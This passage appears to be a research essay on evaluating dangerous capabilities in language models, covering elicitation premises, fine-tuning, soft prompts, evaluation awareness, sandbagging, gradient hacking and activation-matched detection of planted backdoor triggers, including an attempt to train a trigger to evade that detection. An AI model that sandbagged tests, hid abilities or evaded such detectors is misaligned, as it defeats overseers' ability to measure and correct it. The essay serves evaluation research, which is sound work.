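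The Wikipedia experiment follows the same pattern, with a 38% loss on medicine, chemistry and the environment, though the weak filter caused a 7% loss just by leaving out biology articles. Some of this loss may be unavoidable. Roland and colleagues and Cloud and colleagues both acknowledge that if making a pathogen and making a vaccine require the same knowledge, no arrangement of the weights can remove one ability and leave the other intact.

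### What this suggests about ordinary training

Developers have to control the gradients first because ordinary training does not seem to put a subject such as virology in a small set of weights that they could later delete. Cloud and colleagues note that finding the exact sub-network for a task in a finished model has proved very difficult, and that models pruned to remove a concept can quickly relearn it. The experiment with shared weights suggests that subjects end up mixed together because ordinary training changes any weight when doing so reduces the error, and sharing weights between subjects reduces it further. This also fits the evidence that experts in ordinary models handle many unrelated topics.

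The inference has several weaknesses. Researchers may miss a set of weights because their search methods are poor, particularly if the set is scattered across the network. Biology knowledge doesn't collect in the designated neurons without special training, but those neurons were chosen arbitrarily, and it may collect in others. Biology and cybersecurity are also broad subjects that overlap with many others. A narrow ability has less to share with other abilities, and the backdoor in Liu and colleagues' face-recognition network did sit in neurons that stayed dormant on ordinary pictures.

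The results with REX suggest that ordinary training already separates hazardous knowledge to some extent. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, the target experts stayed fixed during step 3, so any hazardous knowledge they held came from ordinary training. They held only part of the total, but more than random experts would be expected to hold.

Models with a known removable part could help settle whether ordinary training spreads a subject across the weights, much as password-locked models help test elicitation. Researchers could train two models on the same text, one with selective gradient masking and one without, and run the same search for biology weights on both. If the search found the parameters designated for biology in the first model but no comparable set in the second, that would be much stronger evidence that ordinary training spreads the subject out. If it also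 missed the designated parameters, its failure on the ordinary model would be very weak evidence of such spreading.

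## What a capability evaluation can conclude

When a model fails a test for a dangerous skill, it is tempting to conclude that it lacks the skill. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The test tasks represent the use that the testers are worried about.
2. The elicitation was strong enough to bring out what the model can do.
3. The model did not resist the elicitation.
4. Real users cannot elicit more than the testers did.

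If any of these is false, a model could fail the test and still be dangerous.

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a capability evaluation sets an upper limit on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be how many deliberate security flaws a coding model inserts into a company's software each month. Testers build a similar task, get the best performance they can from the model, and use the result to estimate the worst that could happen in real use. Setting such a limit is a more modest goal than proving that an ability is absent, because the model may have some of the ability as long as the estimate is low enough.

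### Whether the tasks resemble the real use

A model can fail a test for reasons that wouldn't matter in practice. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an account of biology exercises in which teams worked with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2. The teams had significant operational problems, some of which may have come from the software around the model and not from the model, so better software might have raised their results.

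Success can be just as hard to interpret. In one test in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a report on the model's tests and safeguards), the model had to design DNA fragments that would get past DNA manufacturers' screening systems. Anthropic doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work biologically, and plans to drop the test.

The best way to defend the first premise is to test easier components of the dangerous task. If a model can't do a necessary component, it can't do the whole task alone. But a person might do that component for it, so developers also need to test people and models together. In one of Anthropic's exercises, teams used Mythos 5.1 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Some teams had a specialist in plant disease and others had a general microbiologist, and graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans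 apart.

### Prompting a model that doesn't refuse

One of the two standard elicitation methods is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Redwood Research divides the case for this method into three assumptions:

- Testers have listed the plausible reasons why the model might underperform. It might be averse to causing harm, imitate what a person would write instead of working out the best answer, or sandbag.
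- Helpful-only training has removed most of these.
- The ones that remain are unlikely.

Whether the second assumption holds depends on how widely the model underperforms. A general aversion to dangerous tasks would probably appear during helpful-only training, so the training should remove it. Sandbagging on one strategically important test might never appear in training.

Even a general aversion can partly survive in a helpful-only model. The final version of Mythos 5.1 refused enough requests to lower its scores on several biology tests, so Anthropic reported scores from an earlier helpful-only version. That version also occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic believes this didn't significantly affect its conclusions. It may also have been less capable than the final version, although Anthropic calls it representative. Testing a helpful-only version of the final model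 would remove the doubt about whether the two differ in capability.

Results also vary with the person writing the prompts. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. Anthropic's science fellows found that they needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions that drew out useful information. A low score from one tester is therefore weak evidence about what a more skilled user could get from the model.

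### Fine-tuning on the task itself

The other standard method is to fine-tune the model on some examples of the dangerous task and test it on others. This also depends on three assumptions: a model that underperforms on the test examples also underperforms on the training examples, the training penalises underperformance, and the penalty is large enough to eliminate it.

The first assumption can fail when there are few tasks. In an example from Redwood Research, testers collect ten dangerous tasks, train the model on five and test it on the other five. The test tasks include colluding with another model. If the model underperforms only on collusion, training on the first five tasks may not correct this. Training on other tasks likewise failed to bring out the hidden skills of Oak, the model in Taylor and colleagues' audit that hid only its computer-security skills. But if testers add examples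 of collusion to the training, they may teach the model to collude.

The model may also recognise that it didn't write the demonstrations. It could then imitate them well during training and still underperform when it writes its own answers. One remedy is to insert human-written passages at irregular points in the model's own text, so it can't predict who will write the next word.

The second assumption fails if the model is better at the task than the people demonstrating it, or if its best approach is unlike theirs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts. Training an agent to work like a person could therefore make it worse. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations. If the model avoids good strategies, testers can also suggest one and check whether the model carries it out competently.

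Redwood Research finds the third assumption plausible in most cases, because "stop underperforming" is a simple change that a few examples should teach. The experiments with password-locked models mostly support this. The assumption is less reliable if the model underperforms on only a few of many training tasks, since underperforming on those few hardly affects its average error.

Experiments in which researchers deliberately hide a model's ability only show that fine-tuning can restore performance to a level already measured. Nobody can run the same test for an ability greater than any yet observed, because there is no measured level to compare the result with.

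### Measuring distance with soft prompts

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes a method between ordinary prompting, which may miss an existing ability, and fine-tuning, which may teach a new one. A soft prompt consists of lists of numbers, called soft tokens, that testers insert into the model's input in place of words. Gradient descent, the procedure used in ordinary training, adjusts these numbers to reduce the model's error on a task while all the model's weights stay fixed.

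The number of soft tokens needed gives a measure of how far the model is from a behaviour:

conditional distance = the smallest number of soft tokens that brings the model's error down to a chosen threshold

In one task, models had to find a route across a small grid. Of the numbers of soft tokens that Nordby tried, the smallest that met a threshold of 0.7 was 16 for a model with 70 million weights and 4 for one with 160 million, so the larger model was closer to the behaviour.

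The table shows the error of the model with 160 million weights on three tasks. The size of the error can't be compared between tasks, but how quickly it falls is informative.

| Soft tokens | Repeating one token | Finding a route | Predicting chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 3.80 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.177 | 1.08 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 0.0007 | 0.673 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.593 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.611 | 1.01 |

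A single soft token was almost enough for repetition, so the model already had that ability. In chess, the error kept falling slightly with more soft tokens, up to 1,024, but even the best model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suspects that the models had little hidden chess ability and that the prompts mostly improved surface features such as the format of the moves.

Keeping the weights fixed doesn't rule out teaching the model a task, because a long soft prompt can also hold information about it. Nordby trained the chess prompts on about 28 million tokens. Success with a few soft tokens is therefore much better evidence of an existing ability than success with hundreds.

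A long distance is weak evidence that an ability is absent, because the search for a soft prompt can fail. In the route-finding task, the error was higher with 64 tokens than with 16, perhaps because Nordby had to stop training early. The measured distance can therefore be too long, which is more dangerous in a safety test than one that is too short. The models were also small, with at most 1.1 billion weights.

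### Whether the model resists

The third premise would be safe if models couldn't sandbag or didn't know when someone was testing them. Redwood Research's judgement that the models of its time could barely do the necessary reasoning is out of date. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, was 32%.

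As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. The audits also examined behaviour rather than dangerous skills, and a model that recognises a test might perform better on it. Even so, testers can no longer assume that a model won't recognise a test.

The best reply is that sandbagging is hard to do successfully. If a model underperforms on only a few tasks, it will do suspiciously badly on them compared with similar tasks or with smaller models. If it underperforms on many, it has to keep doing so while engineers constantly train it to do better. This reply is convincing for skills such as programming, where people know roughly how well a model should do, but weak for unusual skills, such as a model manipulating its own activations to fool a monitor, where nobody knows what to expect.

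A more speculative worry is gradient hacking, in which a model arranges its own calculations so that training can't remove the underperformance. Nordby argues that a model trained by gradient descent can't hide its workings from the same procedure. That may be true in principle, but a search can still get stuck, as some of the soft prompts did. Redwood Research suggests that adding noise or training only parts of the model might defeat gradient hacking, which would require a model with very advanced abilities.

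### Whether users could elicit more

The fourth premise compares the testers with everyone who will use the model. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the comparison can fairly favour the testers. Redwood Research imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors acting as attackers. They would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists who might misuse the model. When somebody invents a better way to prompt or fine-tune models, the developer can repeat the tests and restrict access if the results are worse.

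None of this works once people can download the weights. They can fine-tune the model, delete parts of it or change its activations, and the developer can't take the copies back. The testers would have to match everyone who will ever work on the model, including people using methods that don't exist yet.

The risk implied by a test result therefore depends on how people can access the model. Suppose a model fails at a dangerous task with every prompt but succeeds after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. If users can only send it prompts, they probably can't get the ability, unless someone steals the weights. If they can download it, the score after fine-tuning is the relevant one. Whether the training revealed the ability or taught it then makes little difference to the risk, which depends on how easily people could get the same ability from other models they can already download. If the developer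 offers fine-tuning as a service, the risk is somewhere in between, because the developer can check what customers train the model on.

Access also determines whether safeguards should count. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for biology and computer security. Those safeguards alone could cause a low score for Fable on a hacking test, and the score would then reveal nothing about Mythos.

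Findings about what a model can do and what it refuses to do are more useful when a developer reports them separately. In a test of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the helpful-only version was well below the level needed to run an influence operation on its own, and that the fully trained version refused. If somebody removed the safeguards, only the first finding would still be relevant.

### When nobody knows what to look for

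All these methods require testers to suspect a particular ability. Coverage measures can identify subjects that the tests have missed, but not what the model would do if someone asked about them. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to find unusual behaviour without a suspicion to start from. Their method works as follows:

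1. Take the suspect model and a public model that is probably clean, called the anchor.
2. Run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and record its activations.
3. Fine-tune the anchor until it produces similar activations on those prompts.
4. Run a broader set of prompts through both models and rank them by how much the activations differ.

The ordinary prompts are unlikely to include the trigger for a hidden behaviour, so the anchor doesn't learn to imitate that behaviour. A large difference between the suspect and the anchor on a new prompt suggests that the suspect is doing something the anchor hasn't learned.

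Haselhorst and colleagues tested this with 518 groups of ten prompts. They had trained one suspect model to produce a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Two groups of prompts came close to this trigger. The group about Harry Potter was about six standard deviations above the average difference, and the group about obsession with another fictional franchise was about three above. An investigator could have used these two groups to guess the trigger.

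The method also worked on a password-locked model that answered multiple-choice questions almost at random without its password. The group of multiple-choice questions stood out clearly, even though none contained the password. A tester would learn that the model does something odd with these questions, but not how well it could answer them.

The researchers then tried to train the Harry Potter response to evade detection. In the most extreme attempt, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 86th place, but the hidden response occurred on only 13% of triggers instead of all of them.

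Results were weaker for behaviour that nobody had planted for the experiment. When the researchers looked for political censorship in DeepSeek-7B, none of the relevant groups was in the top ten. All the models tested had between seven and nine billion weights. The method also needs prompts that resemble the trigger, so a trigger made of random characters would be almost impossible to find. Haselhorst and colleagues note that a clean result does not prove that a hidden behaviour is absent.

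The method is better at finding planted behaviours than ordinary latent abilities. If the suspect and the anchor learned the same obscure skill from web text, their activations might hardly differ on questions about it, and the method would miss the skill.

### What rules and system cards say

The most detailed official rules on elicitation are in the European Commission's voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Signing is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, whose rules for these models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

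The safety chapter covers all four premises to some extent. It commits signatories to:

- use elicitation methods that minimise both under-elicitation and sandbagging, for example by fine-tuning the model or giving it more computing time;
- elicit at least as much as the people who might misuse the model could, and match the tools it will have in normal use;
- give evaluation teams access, where appropriate, to activations, gradients and the version with the fewest safeguards;
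- include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour;
- report how they elicited the model's abilities;
- leave a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation.

The code leaves much of this to judgement, since it gives fine-tuning only as an example and doesn't specify the size of the margin. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. After release, outside evaluators get free access to the most capable version and the one with the fewest safeguards, but that provision doesn't mention fine-tuning.

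Suppose a developer considers a score of 60% dangerous, and its elicitation method has missed up to 15 points in models with deliberately hidden abilities. The developer could use those 15 points as a safety margin and treat any score above 45% as dangerous. The margin would be too small if natural abilities were harder to elicit than artificially hidden ones.

Small details of a test can matter as much as the margin. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what developers have reported about elicitation with the code. It records, for example, whether a model had five attempts at a question. Five independent attempts would raise a 20% chance of success to about 67%. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities.

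One threshold in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 is whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic considers it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model crosses this threshold, so it assumes that Mythos 5.1 does and applies safeguards. The decision therefore doesn't depend on inferring from failed tests that the model lacks the capability.

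The second threshold is whether the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic concluded that it could not, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. This conclusion does depend on the four premises, especially the premise that more skilled users wouldn't get better ideas from the model. Anthropic restricted access to some of the model's biology abilities anyway.

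Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision on this threshold for Mythos 5.2, but objects that Anthropic doesn't make clear what higher score would have changed the decision. Without that score, outsiders can't tell how much hidden ability the decision allows for.

### From chance to a good score

In a made-up example, a model answers 400 four-option questions about faults in electronic circuits and gets 26% right, where guessing would score 25%. Testers then fine-tune it on 50 similar questions with correct answers, and its score on the original questions rises to 71%.

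The first score was weak evidence of a missing ability even before the fine-tuning. With 400 questions, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the model's true score could be 30%. A model could reach that by knowing about 7% of the answers and guessing the rest.

The rise to 71% has several possible explanations, so the testers run four controls:

| Control | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model, with five worked examples in the prompt | 33% |
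| Same model, fine-tuned on the 50 questions with shuffled answers | 32% |
| Similar model trained without texts on electronics, fine-tuned on the 50 correct answers | 39% |
| First fine-tuned model, tested on a kind of circuit missing from the 50 questions | 66% |

The first two controls suggest that learning the format explains only about seven points of the 45-point rise. The similar model reached 39%, so most of the remaining rise probably came from a capability the first model already had. The good score on a new kind of circuit also suggests that the model didn't just learn a narrow rule from the demonstrations. Excess description length could be used as a further check, since it measures how much the model learned from the demonstrations.

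The testers can therefore report that the model had a latent ability to find circuit faults, but not that it was sandbagging, because nothing shows that it underperformed deliberately. They also don't know whether the ability was in a little-used part of the network.

If the similar model had also reached 70%, the demonstrations would probably have taught the skill. The testers would then report that 50 examples are enough to give the model the ability, which would be just as important for a downloadable model. If fine-tuning had left the score at 26%, the testers couldn't report that the ability was absent. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred demonstrations to unlock multiple-choice questions, so 50 might have been too few.

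### What an evaluator may report

A report should state who tried to elicit the ability, what access they had and how much effort they made, because a failure to elicit it means little without those details. The table gives the strongest claim each kind of result supports on its own and a control that would strengthen that claim.

| Result | What the evaluator may report | Control that would strengthen the report |
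|---|---|---|
| The model fails with ordinary prompts | It doesn't show the ability under these conditions | Repeat the test on a helpful-only version, with worked examples and suitable tools |
| A helpful-only version fails with many prompts | Users who can only send prompts are unlikely to get the ability with similar skill and effort | Have several subject experts write prompts, and search for soft prompts |
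| The model fails after fine-tuning on the task | This amount of training neither revealed nor taught the ability | Use the same training on a model with the ability deliberately hidden |
| The model succeeds after fine-tuning | Anyone who can repeat the training can get the ability | Use the same training on a similar model that lacks the ability, and train on shuffled answers |
| Activation matching finds nothing unusual | The method found no sign of a hidden behaviour on the prompts used | Plant a similar behaviour in a copy of the model and check that the method finds it |
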